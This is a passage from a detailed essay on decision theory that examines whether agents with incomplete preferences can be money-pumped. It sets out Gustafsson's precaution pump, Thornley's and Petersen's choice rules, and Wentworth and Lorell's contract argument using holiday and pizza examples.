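The agent therefore can't rationally refuse the first offer, and it pays the $50. The argument needs the precaution principle only for the two longer paths. The last step relies only on the agent's preference for paying $50 over $100.

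### Raising the price

The loss can exceed $50. Gustafsson describes a version in which the agent first chooses between paying the exploiter a large sum to go away and facing a long series of these pumps, with gradually smaller payments. The holiday example illustrates this.

Suppose the broker puts four new offers before the original ones:

- the scuba trip minus $100;
- the scuba trip minus $150;
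- the safari minus $50;
- the safari minus $100.

If the agent refuses all of these, it faces the original four offers, and it predicts that it will then pay $50 for the scuba trip. So at the last of the new offers, it in effect chooses between the safari minus $100 and the scuba trip minus $50. It has a gap between these and might take either. To avoid the risk of ending up with the safari minus $100, it would take the safari minus $50 when that was offered. At the offer before that, it would have a gap between the scuba trip minus $150 and the safari minus $50, so it might pay the $150. To avoid that risk, it pays $100 straight away.

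Each further set of four offers adds $50 to what the agent would pay at the start. With twenty sets, it would pay $1,000 for a trip it could have kept for free by refusing all eighty offers.

This works only if the gaps persist as the charges rise. They do under the two utility functions, because the broker raises the price of both trips together. The agent never has to compare a scuba trip and a safari whose charges differ by more than $100, and the gap closes only at a difference of $200. A real agent's preferences might change as it ran short of money, so Gustafsson's extension requires preferences that are robust to small differences in money. Under a similar condition, he extends the pump for circular preferences until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

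### The remaining premises

Gustafsson lists ten premises in all:

| Premise | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Weak insensitivity to souring | For any gap, at least one of the two options can become slightly worse without closing it |
| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | If this is true of one option, it is true of the other |
| Decision-tree separability | At a gap, the agent may pick either option, whatever it turned down earlier |
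| Irrationality of single sourings, rational decomposition and future-choice independence | Together with separability, these yield the precaution principle |
| Backward induction at points reachable without irrational choices | The agent can take its later choices into account |
| Possibility of the Precaution Money Pump | An agent could face these four offers |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay for something one knew one could keep for free |
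| Preferential invulnerability | Links the loss in this possible case to a fault in the agent's preferences |

Anyone who already accepts the precaution principle can drop the three premises listed in the same row. They still need Separability, because the agent must be free to choose either option when it has a preferential gap between them.

The length of the list matters because people sometimes present money-pump results as though they were mathematical theorems. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions, which might be false, and that one assumption crucial to the argument for Completeness is probably false.

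Two of the premises concern sourings. Gustafsson regards one, weak insensitivity, as a stipulation about which cases count as gaps. If making either option even slightly worse would settle the comparison, he is content to treat the agent as indifferent. He regards the other, symmetry, as a substantive claim about rational preferences. He reasons that a gap reflects some perplexity about how two options compare, and that if this perplexity persists when one option is made slightly worse, it should also persist when the other is made slightly worse instead.

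The pump needs symmetry because it uses soured versions of both trips. Applying the two premises repeatedly to the gap between A and B yields A− and B−, and then A−−, while preserving the gaps that the pump relies on.

There may be exceptions, such as when someone can't compare existing with never existing. Their life could be slightly worse, but it is hard to see what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson responds by restricting the theory to outcomes that could result from some decision the agent might face.

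Another possible exception is an agent that cares only about things that come in whole units, such as coins of the smallest denomination. For such an agent, there may be no souring small enough to use. Gustafsson suggests replacing the certain loss with a chance of a loss. The exploiter would then get the money only some of the time, but would still risk nothing.

Gustafsson defends Completeness against the objection that it is too strong a requirement because no one has considered every possible pair of options. He replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. He compares this to a calculator, which has a method for adding numbers but doesn't store the answer to every sum. On this view, an agent can satisfy Completeness if it has a method that would produce a ranking whenever it needed one.

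Preferential invulnerability makes the argument relevant even to agents that will never meet such a broker. Gustafsson claims that certain preferences would lead an otherwise rational agent into a loss in some possible situation, and that this is enough to show they are irrational. He isn't predicting that anyone will exploit the agent.

The agent might object that it did nothing wrong by paying the $50, since it couldn't make its later self keep the scuba trip. The sophisticated agent with the holiday voucher could say something similar, because it knew that its tastes would change. Gustafsson considers this objection for circular preferences and agrees that the first choice seems rational given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent can't rely on itself to make the later choices.

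If the reply carries over to gaps, the holiday agent is in a worse position than the agent with the voucher. The holiday agent's tastes don't change, and it could keep the scuba trip by refusing four offers in a row. The only reason it can't count on doing so is that it expects to take the safari at offer 3, as a precaution against what it might pick at offer 4.

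## The view that choosing by whole plans does protect it

The holiday agent pays $50 in the four-offer sequence only to guard against what it might do at the last offer. But at that offer it has a preferential gap between the safari minus $50 (B−) and the scuba trip (A), so it could refuse B− without acting against its preferences. If it followed a rule that made it refuse, and knew this, it would have no reason to pay.

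Several authors have proposed rules of this kind. The rules settle what the agent does when its preferences leave the choice open, but the gap in those preferences remains, since the agent still doesn't prefer A to B−.

### Keeping the status quo

People are often reluctant to swap what they own. One explanation is that owning a thing changes their preferences. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), the economist Michael Mandler considered the possibility that their preferences stay the same but are incomplete, and that they keep what they have when those preferences don't settle the choice. In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005), he argued that intransitive choices can be rational for someone with incomplete preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists him with Savage, Aumann and Bewley among those who deny that rationality requires Completeness.

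The holiday agent shows how such choices can look inconsistent. If it holds the scuba trip (A), it refuses to swap it for the safari (B). If it holds the safari, it refuses to swap it for the scuba trip plus $50 (A+). But if it holds A and can have A+, it takes A+. An observer who took each refusal to mean "what I have is at least as good" would infer that A ≿ B, B ≿ A+ and A+ ≻ A, which is a cycle. This inference ignores the fact that the agent's choices depend on what it holds. The agent loses nothing, because it never makes the swaps that would complete the cycle.

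This is the same policy as the veto rule for myopic agents, and it defeats the Precaution Money Pump. The agent refuses A− and A−− because it prefers A, and refuses B and B− because it has a gap between each of them and A. It keeps the scuba trip without paying or looking ahead.

The main drawback, as we have seen, is that the agent also stays with A when swapping for the safari would have let it go on to A+. The rule also needs a status quo. Suppose that in Hammond's example the agent starts with no holiday and chooses today whether tomorrow's options will be "B or A−" or "A or B−". It has nothing to keep, so the rule doesn't stop it from ending up with A− or B−.

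### Never taking less than it turned down

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule based on what the agent has turned down instead of what it holds. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down an option X won't choose any option that it strictly disprefers to X.

In the two-swap pump, an agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A−. In the four-offer sequence, an agent that reaches offer 4 has turned down the free safari, so it refuses B− and keeps A. It therefore doesn't need to take the safari at offer 3 as a precaution, and the argument that it must pay at offer 1 fails.

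Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can predict its later choices.

1. The agent foresaw this choice. It would not have given up X if it preferred X to both Y and Z, so it doesn't prefer X to both.
2. Suppose the rule forbids Y, because the agent prefers X to Y. The agent must then take Z.
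3. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z.
4. But if it preferred X to Y and Y to Z, it would also prefer X to Z by transitivity. It would then prefer X to both, which step 1 ruled out.

Thornley says that the same reasoning extends to larger trees. Without advance knowledge, step 1 fails, and an agent that gave up A could be left with only A− and A−− to choose from. He thinks we should blame that loss on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences.

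I think the rule isn't enough on its own at the start of a sequence, though. Suppose the agent knows that it always picks the safari when its preferences allow either trip. At offer 1, it predicts that if it refuses, it will take B at offer 3. It has a gap between A− and B, and it hasn't turned anything down yet. So neither its preferences nor Thornley's rule, read literally, stops it from paying the $50.

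Nothing requires the agent to pay either, so the pump no longer forces a loss. But the agent could still end up with A− when it could have had A. It would avoid this by comparing A− with everything it could reach from offer 1, including A, rather than only with the holiday it expects to take.

### Which options are acceptable in a single choice

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule that compares whole plans in this way. It builds on a rule for single choices from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). Bradley denies that rationality requires Completeness. He thinks anyone who agrees should also deny that it requires transitivity, because transitivity can force an agent to compare things it has no good way of comparing.

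His example is a teacher who knows each student's marks only as a range:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as on a par in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and not clearly worse at English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Bob and Carol each beat the other in one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley says she may do so but isn't rationally required to.

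The example isn't entirely convincing. Bob and Carol look a lot like the scuba trip and the safari, each of which is better in one respect, and the natural verdict there was a gap rather than a tie. If the teacher's ranking has a gap between Bob and Carol, it is transitive after all. This matters little here, because Bradley's weaker condition also holds for every transitive ranking.

That condition is Suzumura consistency, which the gapless ranking lacked in the small-improvement test. The economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced it in 1976. Formally, for any options X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ:

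- if X₁ ≿ X₂, X₂ ≿ X₃, and so on up to Xₙ₋₁ ≿ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

The condition allows gaps anywhere in the ranking. It holds exactly when the ranking has a completion, meaning a complete and transitive ranking that keeps all the agent's existing preferences. If the ranking is complete, the condition amounts to transitivity.

Bradley finds maximality too lenient when indifference isn't transitive. In the teacher's case, maximality rules out Bob because Ann ranks above him, but it allows Carol, whom the teacher considers exactly as good as Bob. Bradley thinks that if two options are equally good, either both should be permissible or neither should be.

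He therefore proposes strong maximality, which works by elimination:

1. Remove every option to which the agent strictly prefers some other available option.
2. Remove every remaining option that the agent finds exactly as good as one already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to remove.

Whatever is left is strongly maximal. The teacher may choose only Ann.

Bradley proves that, with a finite set of alternatives, this procedure always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent is Suzumura consistent. The earlier gapless ranking fails this condition, because A+ ≻ A but the agent is indifferent between B and each of the scuba trips. Step 1 removes A. Step 2 removes B, which is as good as A, and then A+, which is as good as B, so the agent has nothing left to choose.

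Bradley also proves that strong maximality and ordinary maximality are equivalent for transitive preferences. The holiday agent's preferences are transitive, since they come from two utility functions. So for this agent, an option is strongly maximal if the agent prefers no other available option to it, and any protection from money pumps has to come from what Petersen adds.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

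Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies Bradley's test to plans and adds a condition about the past. Let n₀ be the start of the decision tree, n the node the agent has reached, and S(n) the set of strongly maximal plans among those still available at n. DSM permits a plan p at n if and only if:

- (a) p is in S(n); and
- (b) there is no plan q in S(n) such that q was in S(n₀) and p was not.

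Condition (a) excludes any plan that is unacceptable given what the agent can still reach. Condition (b) applies when some of the remaining plans were acceptable at the start and others weren't, and it requires the agent to follow one that was. The holiday agent therefore rejects any plan that is strictly worse than one available earlier, as long as it still has an acceptable plan that isn't.

The last proviso matters if the agent makes a mistake. Suppose it has given up A and can now get only A− or A−−. The plans leading to these outcomes were both unacceptable at the start, so (b) excludes nothing and the agent takes A−. Thornley's rule, read literally, would forbid both.

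DSM never requires the agent to act against a preference, because it selects only among plans that already satisfy (a). Resolute choice, by contrast, required the agent in the earlier voucher example to go diving even though by then it would rather have stayed at home. The DSM agent uses its history only when its preferences don't settle the choice.

In the two-swap pump, the agent can end up with A, B or A−. It prefers A to A−, so only A and B are acceptable at the start. It may keep the scuba trip or swap it for the safari. If it swaps, it then faces B and A−. It has a gap between these, so both satisfy (a), but only B was acceptable at the start, so it must keep the safari. Gustafsson's precaution principle would have forbidden the first swap, but under DSM the swap is safe.

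In the four-offer sequence, each plan consists of refusing offers until a particular one arrives, or refusing them all. At the start A beats A− and A−−, and B beats B−, so only A and B are acceptable:

| Offer reached | Outcomes still available | Acceptable under (a) | Permitted after (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−, A−−, B, B−, A | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A−−, B, B−, A | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | B, B−, A | A, B | A, B |
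| 4 | B−, A | A, B− | A |

To get either A or B, the agent must refuse the first two offers. At offer 3 it may take the safari or go on. At offer 4 it must keep the scuba trip, because at the start it preferred B to B− and preferred no other outcome to A. It pays nothing on any permitted path.

Condition (b) makes a difference only in the last row. In the first three rows, the unbeaten trips are still available and (a) excludes all the soured ones. At offer 4 the free safari is gone, so nothing available beats B−, and the agent can refuse it only for a reason outside the remaining choice. Under Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability, lost options cannot supply such a reason, so DSM conflicts with the principle.

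Charging more doesn't help the broker. In the eighty-offer version, where by Gustafsson's reasoning the agent pays $1,000, every offer except the free safari is a soured version of one of the two trips. The acceptable outcomes are still A and B, and the agent refuses everything else.

DSM also handles the cases where the status quo rule failed. In Hammond's example, the agent may choose either pair today, and tomorrow it takes the unsoured trip from that pair. If it can swap A for B and then B for A+, it must make the first swap, because it prefers A+ to A, so the plan of keeping A is unacceptable from the start. After that it may keep B or take A+.

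To apply (b), the agent has to know which plans were acceptable at the start. It doesn't have to remember every offer it refused, because it could work out the acceptable outcomes once and keep the list. But an agent that reached offer 4 with neither the list nor any memory of the safari would again be free to take B−.

### What DSM guarantees

Petersen distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to suffer a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences permit but don't require it to. Petersen calls an opportunistic agent invulnerable.

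He proves six main results about agents that satisfy Suzumura consistency:

| Result | How the agent chooses | What it faces | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | myopically, by strong maximality | no chance | its preferences never compel a sure loss |
| 2 | naively, by DSM | no chance | it never follows a dominated plan |
| 3 | naively, by DSM | chance that does not depend on its plans | its judgements of plans stay consistent over time |
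| 4 | by backward induction, with strong maximality | no chance | it may still follow a dominated plan |
| 5 | by backward induction, with DSM | no chance | it reaches an outcome that was acceptable at the start |
| 6 | by backward induction, with DSM | any chance, including chance that depends on its plans | its judgements of plans stay consistent over time |

The first result holds without DSM or foresight. If a myopic agent's preferences compel it to accept a trade, it must strictly prefer what it gets to what it gives up, because otherwise it could refuse. In a series of compelled trades, the agent therefore strictly prefers each option to the one before. For the series to end in a sure loss, the agent would also have to prefer something it held earlier to what it ends up with, and Suzumura consistency rules this out.

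This doesn't refute Gustafsson's claim to have a forcing pump against incomplete preferences, because he and Petersen use "forcing" in slightly different senses. In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent's preferences compel it to pay only when combined with the precaution principle and backward induction. A myopic agent would refuse the first two offers, since it prefers A to both. It could still incur a loss by taking B− at offer 4 after passing up B for free, but nothing would compel it to. The first result therefore leaves open the possibility of an unforced loss, which the later results address.

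### Why the DSM agent never follows a dominated plan

When chance plays no part, a short proof shows that a naive agent, which reconsiders its plans after each step, never moves to a plan that was unacceptable at the start.

The proof relies on a property that Bradley calls Set Contraction: an option that is acceptable in a set remains acceptable when some of the other options are removed. Strong maximality has this property because removing options can't create anything that beats the ones left.

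1. At the start, every plan that satisfies (a) also satisfies (b), since the acceptable plans now are the acceptable plans at the start. So the agent may follow any plan in S(n₀). There is at least one, because the agent is Suzumura consistent and has finitely many plans.
2. Suppose it follows one of these plans, q, for a step. The agent has now lost some other plans but can still complete q. By Set Contraction, q is still acceptable, and so is every other plan from S(n₀) that it can still complete.
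3. Some new plans may have become acceptable in the meantime, because the plans that beat them are gone. But q is still acceptable and was acceptable at the start, so (b) excludes all of these newcomers.
4. The permitted plans are therefore exactly the plans from S(n₀) that the agent can still complete. The same reasoning applies at the next step, and the next, until the tree ends.

The agent can end up with any outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and with no others. It prefers no available outcome to a strongly maximal one, so it never follows a dominated plan.

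DSM lets an agent change its mind along the way, as long as it doesn't move to a plan that it had good reason to reject at the outset. For example, an agent that refuses the first two offers intending to take the safari may then refuse the safari too and keep the scuba trip.

The proof assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed, so it doesn't help the voucher holder whose tastes will have changed by next month.

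### When chance plays a part

In trees that include chance events, a plan specifies what the agent will do after each possible outcome. Petersen calculates a plan's expected utility under each of the agent's utility functions. He assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, even though its preferences are incomplete, and that it ranks any two continuations from a node the same way before and after reaching that node.

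For naive agents, he also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. From these assumptions, he shows that a plan the agent follows is permissible now if and only if its continuation is permissible later.

The last assumption can fail if other people predict what the agent will do. Suppose a broker gives the agent $50 today only if he predicts that it will pay him $20 tomorrow. If he predicts well, planning to pay is worth $30. But once the agent has the $50, it does better by not paying. A naive agent would plan to pay and then abandon the plan. Gaps in its preferences don't cause this, since any agent that likes money would do the same. Petersen notes that the limitation applies equally to agents with complete preferences.

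Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee is weaker than it was without chance. Suppose the holiday agent can swap A for B today. Tomorrow the broker tosses a fair coin and, only if it lands heads, offers A− in exchange for B. The agent has three plans, with these expected scores:

| Plan | Sea | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 10 | 6 |
| Swap, and refuse A− if offered | 6 | 10 |
| Swap, and accept A− if offered | 7.5 | 7.5 |

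None of the three beats another on both scores, so all are acceptable at the start. So if the agent swaps and the coin lands heads, (b) doesn't exclude A−, and the agent may pay $50 for a trip it could have kept for free.

This is consistent with Petersen's result, because the agent took a gamble that no other plan beat, and agents with complete preferences lose gambles too. But the loss is odd, because the agent itself brings about the bad outcome after the coin has landed. An agent that ranked the plans by any fixed weighted average of the two scores would never choose this plan, because whatever the weights, either keeping A or keeping B scores at least 8.

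Thornley's rule would prevent the loss by forbidding A− here, because the agent turned down A. The agent would also avoid the loss if it could toss its own coin today, keeping A on heads and permanently swapping it for the safari on tails. That plan has an expected score of 8 on both functions and beats the plan of accepting A−, so the plan of accepting A− would no longer be acceptable at the start, and DSM would exclude A− tomorrow. Whether DSM protects the agent in this case therefore depends on whether randomizing counts among the agent's plans.

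The calculation also assumes that the agent should judge plans by their overall prospects. Bales, Cohen and Handfield reject that view for agents with incomplete preferences.

### Adding DSM to backward induction

Most decision theorists would expect an agent with foresight to use backward induction. Because gaps in the agent's preferences can leave its later choices open, Petersen uses a "splitting procedure" that Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested in 1995. Wherever the agent might pick either of two options, it solves the problem twice, once assuming it will pick the first and once assuming it will pick the second. It then follows the solution it prefers, or any of them if it has no preference.

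In the two-swap pump, if the agent supposes that it would keep B (the safari) tomorrow, it may keep A today or swap. If it supposes that it would accept A− tomorrow, it must keep A today. The solutions are A and B, so the agent may swap today, intending to keep B.

But intending to keep it isn't enough. Tomorrow, only B and A− are left, and an agent that reapplies ordinary strong maximality finds both acceptable, so it may take A−.

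Petersen's fourth result is that strong maximality with this kind of backward induction doesn't guarantee opportunism. He traces the failure to strong maximality's violation of Set Expansion, another of the properties in Bradley's paper. Set Expansion requires that if two options are both acceptable in a small set and one remains acceptable in a larger set, the other does too. Under strong maximality, B and A− are both acceptable when they are the only options, but once A is added, only B remains acceptable. Backward induction compares options locally, in the small set, so it doesn't rule out A−.

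Bradley thinks it is entirely proper for Set Expansion to fail. If an improved version of one of two incomparable options becomes available, the agent should stop choosing the original but may still choose the other option. Insisting on Set Expansion to repair backward induction would therefore be a mistake, since it would amount to abolishing preference gaps. In a talk at Oxford, Petersen (2024) presented the same failure for ordinary maximality. He said that maximality does not guarantee dynamic consistency with backward induction, even when the agent's preferences contain no cycles.

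DSM fixes this by using the larger set again. At the second swap, (b) excludes A−, so the agent predicts that it will keep B, and does. In the four-offer sequence, it predicts that it would keep A at offer 4, so at offer 3 it may take B or go on to A. If it expects to take B, then at offer 1 it has a gap between B and A−, and an agent with only Thornley's rule could choose A−. The DSM agent refuses to pay because A was available at the start and beat A−.

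Petersen's fifth result is that, in trees without chance, an agent using DSM with backward induction and splitting always reaches a strongly maximal outcome. His sixth extends the consistency result to trees with chance and drops the assumption that probabilities don't depend on plans.

The sixth result concerns only the plans that the agent would actually carry out. The sophisticated agent facing the predicting broker foresees that it wouldn't pay the $20, so it never plans to pay and never gets the $50. It is consistent, but it would have done better if it could have committed itself to paying. A resolute agent would get the $50 and then pay. Petersen gives no separate proofs for resolute choice because a resolute agent, by construction, avoids plans that looked worse at the start.

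Petersen notes that he didn't revise most of the 2023 text to match a later version of the paper. He also lists an article on the same subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, the article characterizes the most permissive preference-based rule of a certain kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

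*Bracketing Cluelessness* uses a similar strategy for choices where we have little idea which act would have better consequences. It defends two theories that leave some prospects unranked and can rank others in cycles. Critics can object that such theories recommend giving up value for nothing over a sequence of choices. The paper answers that a natural extension of the theories to sequences avoids this. As with DSM, the defence changes how the agent chooses over time but keeps its incomplete ranking.

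### Offers the agent did not foresee

All of these results except the first, which needs no foresight, assume that the agent knows the decision tree or at least has probabilities for how it might continue. The agent may be unsure what the broker will offer, but it must have thought of every offer he could make. Petersen separately treats offers that never occurred to the agent, as cases of unawareness.

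Suppose the agent holds A, and the broker offers to swap it for B. The agent thinks this is the only offer, but if it accepts B, it can then swap B for A+. Under DSM the agent may keep A, since it has a gap between A and B. If it does, it learns too late that it could have had A+, which it prefers to A.

Complete preferences wouldn't have helped. An agent indifferent between A and B may keep A for the same reason and will then have the same regret. Petersen therefore blames the loss on what the agent didn't know. This seems right, and it also answers anyone who holds DSM to a standard that expected utility theory can't meet.

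An agent with complete preferences would do better in one kind of case, where the agent with gaps has preferences that aren't transitive. Suppose an agent prefers A to C and C to B, but has a gap between A and B, which Suzumura consistency allows. The agent is offered A or B, doesn't know about C, and picks B. Then C turns up, and the agent swaps B for it. It has ended up with C when it could have had A, which it prefers. An agent with transitive preferences, whether complete or not, would have preferred A to B and taken A at the start. Petersen adds transitivity as a requirement for choices with unforeseen offers.

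Transitive preferences don't protect the agent from every surprise, though. Suppose the holiday agent swaps A for B, expecting no further offers, and the broker then offers A− for B. An agent indifferent between A and B would refuse, since it would prefer B to A−. The holiday agent has a gap between B and A−, and its original tree didn't contain A−, so nothing in that tree marks A− as a bad outcome.

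Petersen extends DSM to such cases by adding the new offers to the old tree and asking what would have been acceptable in the combined tree. A− would not have been, because A was available and the agent prefers A to A−, so the agent keeps the safari (B). It avoids the loss, but only by reliably choosing B over A−, even though it doesn't prefer B to A−.

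## The view that only behaving as if preferences were complete protects it

An agent that preferred the safari (B) to the scuba trip minus $50 (A−) would refuse the broker's surprise offer, as the holiday agent does. In 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that protection from sure loss amounts to acting as if one had such preferences. They claimed that an agent with preferential gaps can do better by its own standards if it commits to a more complete ranking, and that an agent that has made every such improvement will act as if it had a single utility function.

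Wentworth had previously defended the opposite view. He asked what utility function a financial market maximizes, and concluded that a market could maximize none and still be impossible to exploit, because it behaves like a group of traders who each block trades that would hurt them. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that such traders would sign contracts with one another.

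### One pizza for two people

Wentworth and Lorell imagine that they have to share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza. Three times, someone offers to replace their current pizza with a randomly chosen one, and either of them can veto the swap, as the sea lover and the wildlife lover could. Both would accept pepperoni in place of mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

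As a committee, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. This is the pattern from the small-improvement test. Wentworth and Lorell call it strong incompleteness.

Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

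To see what they gain, suppose each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni or sausage. The chances of ending up with each pizza, out of 64, are:

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 |
| John gives up his; David gives up his with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 |

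If both give up their vetoes, John's expected utility rises from 3.23 to 3.34. David's rises only from 3.23 to 3.25, because he gets anchovy less often. If he valued anchovy at 3.9 instead of 3, he would lose by signing.

The last row shows how to avoid this problem. When they sign, David rolls a die and gives up his veto unless he rolls a five or a six. The chance of anchovy is then the same as without a contract, and the only change is that a 3/64 probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Both of them like this change, however much either cares about anchovy.

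Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever preferences are strongly incomplete. John and David end up with anchovy more often as John becomes more likely to give up his veto, and less often as David becomes more likely to give up his. Both effects are continuous, so the two probabilities can be chosen to make the effects cancel out.

The holiday agent could use the same method when it holds the scuba trip (A) and can swap it for the safari and then for the scuba trip plus $50 (A+). Under the veto rule, it keeps A. If the sea lover allows the first swap in exchange for the wildlife lover allowing the second, each ends up a point better off.

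### When no contract is left to sign

Next, we show that a committee with nothing left to gain from such contracts has a utility function. Suppose its preferences are transitive and no three options show the pizza pattern. If the committee has no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z, then it has none between X and Z, since otherwise the three would show the pattern. So the options fall into groups, with no preferences inside any group. If the committee prefers one member of a group to one member of another, it also prefers every member of the first group to every member of the second. We can therefore number the groups from worst to best and use those numbers as utilities.

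This is the reasoning behind Wentworth and Lorell's slogan, "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". They present the argument as a sketch and point out several weaknesses:

- John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could describe a shortsighted agent whose preferences were shaped in advance by a designer, by evolution or by a training process.
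- If people offered to swap one particular pizza for another, the pair might accept a worse pizza in the hope of trading it for a better one. The contract would then have to take into account what each pizza could later be traded for.
- John and David need to agree on how likely each offer is. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, although they might be able to make up for this by betting with each other.

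In the discussion that followed, Wentworth also accepted that if nobody will ever offer one of the trades, the committee gains nothing by filling the gap and is indifferent to doing so.

### Weighted sums

There is a more general mathematical reason to connect undominated plans with utility maximization, and it is easier to see with simpler scores. Suppose the scuba trip, A, now scores 4 for the sea and 1 for wildlife, the safari, B, scores 1 and 4, and a city break by the coast, C, scores 2 and 2. Neither A nor B beats C, because each scores lower than C on one function. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 2.5 on both, so it beats C.

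No weighted sum of the two scores would favour C either. If the sea score has weight w and the wildlife score has weight 1 − w, then:

- A scores 4w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 3w;
- B scores 1w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 3w;
- C scores 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2.

Whatever the weight, the better of A and B scores at least 2.5.

The general result applies when the agent can randomize between its plans and judges lotteries by their expected scores. We can plot each plan as a point, with its sea score on the horizontal axis and its wildlife score on the vertical. Randomizing between two plans gives every point on the straight line between them, so the available points form a convex region. Any point that would beat an undominated point lies directly above it, directly to its right, or both above and to the right, and no such point is available. We can therefore draw a straight line through the undominated point with the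 available region on one side and everything better on the other. The slope of this line gives nonnegative weights for which the plan has the highest available weighted sum.

With more than two utility functions, a flat surface replaces the line. The converse holds if every weight is positive, because any plan that beat the chosen one would also have a higher weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem about groups. If each member and the group as a whole maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

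The pizza contracts fit this result. Adding John's and David's scores gives mushroom 3, anchovy 4, pepperoni 5 and sausage 8, the same ranking they get when both give up their vetoes. The randomized contract maximizes a sum in which David's scores count double. Anchovy and pepperoni then tie at 7, so it doesn't matter how often David gives up his veto.

### Better chances without a better pizza

The randomized contract makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely, but it never replaces a mushroom pizza with a pepperoni one. If the offers are mushroom, anchovy and anchovy again, John and David eat mushroom without the contract and anchovy with it. If the offers are anchovy, pepperoni and mushroom, they eat anchovy without the contract and pepperoni if David has given up his veto. For any three offers and any roll of the die, if the contract changes which pizza they eat, the committee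 has a gap between that pizza and the one it replaces.

So whether the committee should want the contract depends on how to judge gambles. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* examines two principles that conflict in such cases. Under Stochastic Dominance, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. Under Statewise Maximality, an agent needn't prefer one gamble to another if it is guaranteed not to prefer the first's outcome to the second's. The paper defends the first principle, which favours the contract, while the second would allow the committee to do without one.

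The case against C is open to a similar challenge. The coin toss between A and B beats C on expected scores, but the agent prefers neither A nor B to C. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defends Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This rules out preferring the coin toss to C. The paper proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes. Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. The paper takes the conflict as a reason to look for a theory without Independence.

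The committee picture makes this dispute easy to miss. John and David each have a complete ranking and care about their own expected utility, so they both sign. A single agent with a gap between anchovy and pepperoni may not judge its prospects by expected utility. But Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) also compares plans by their expected scores, so anyone who defends gaps with DSM can't object to this part of Wentworth and Lorell's argument.

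### Agents that don't need the contract

Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell consider only agents that follow the myopic veto rule. An agent that foresees the swaps from A to B to A+ and compares whole plans ends up with A+ or B. The contract was supposed to turn some chance of A into a chance of A+, but this agent would never end up with A, even without the contract.

Petersen gives a similar diagnosis in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, saying that Wentworth and Lorell's agent looks only one step ahead and leaves its current position only for something it strictly prefers.

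An agent that doesn't know A+ is coming may keep A and miss out. But Thornley points out that it will also never find out what it missed, so this gives it no reason to change its preferences. He accepts that a farsighted designer might sometimes do well to fill the gaps in a shortsighted agent's preferences, but he considers this a different conclusion from the traditional one, which was that capable agents would see for themselves that they had to act like utility maximizers.

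Even the designer needs to know something about the offers to come. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+. In the other, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, the safari plus $50. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses a sure gain with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, so filling the gap in favor of either option doesn't help. If the first situation instead has probability 0.6, the designer can reduce the risk to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B, but only foresight would eliminate it.

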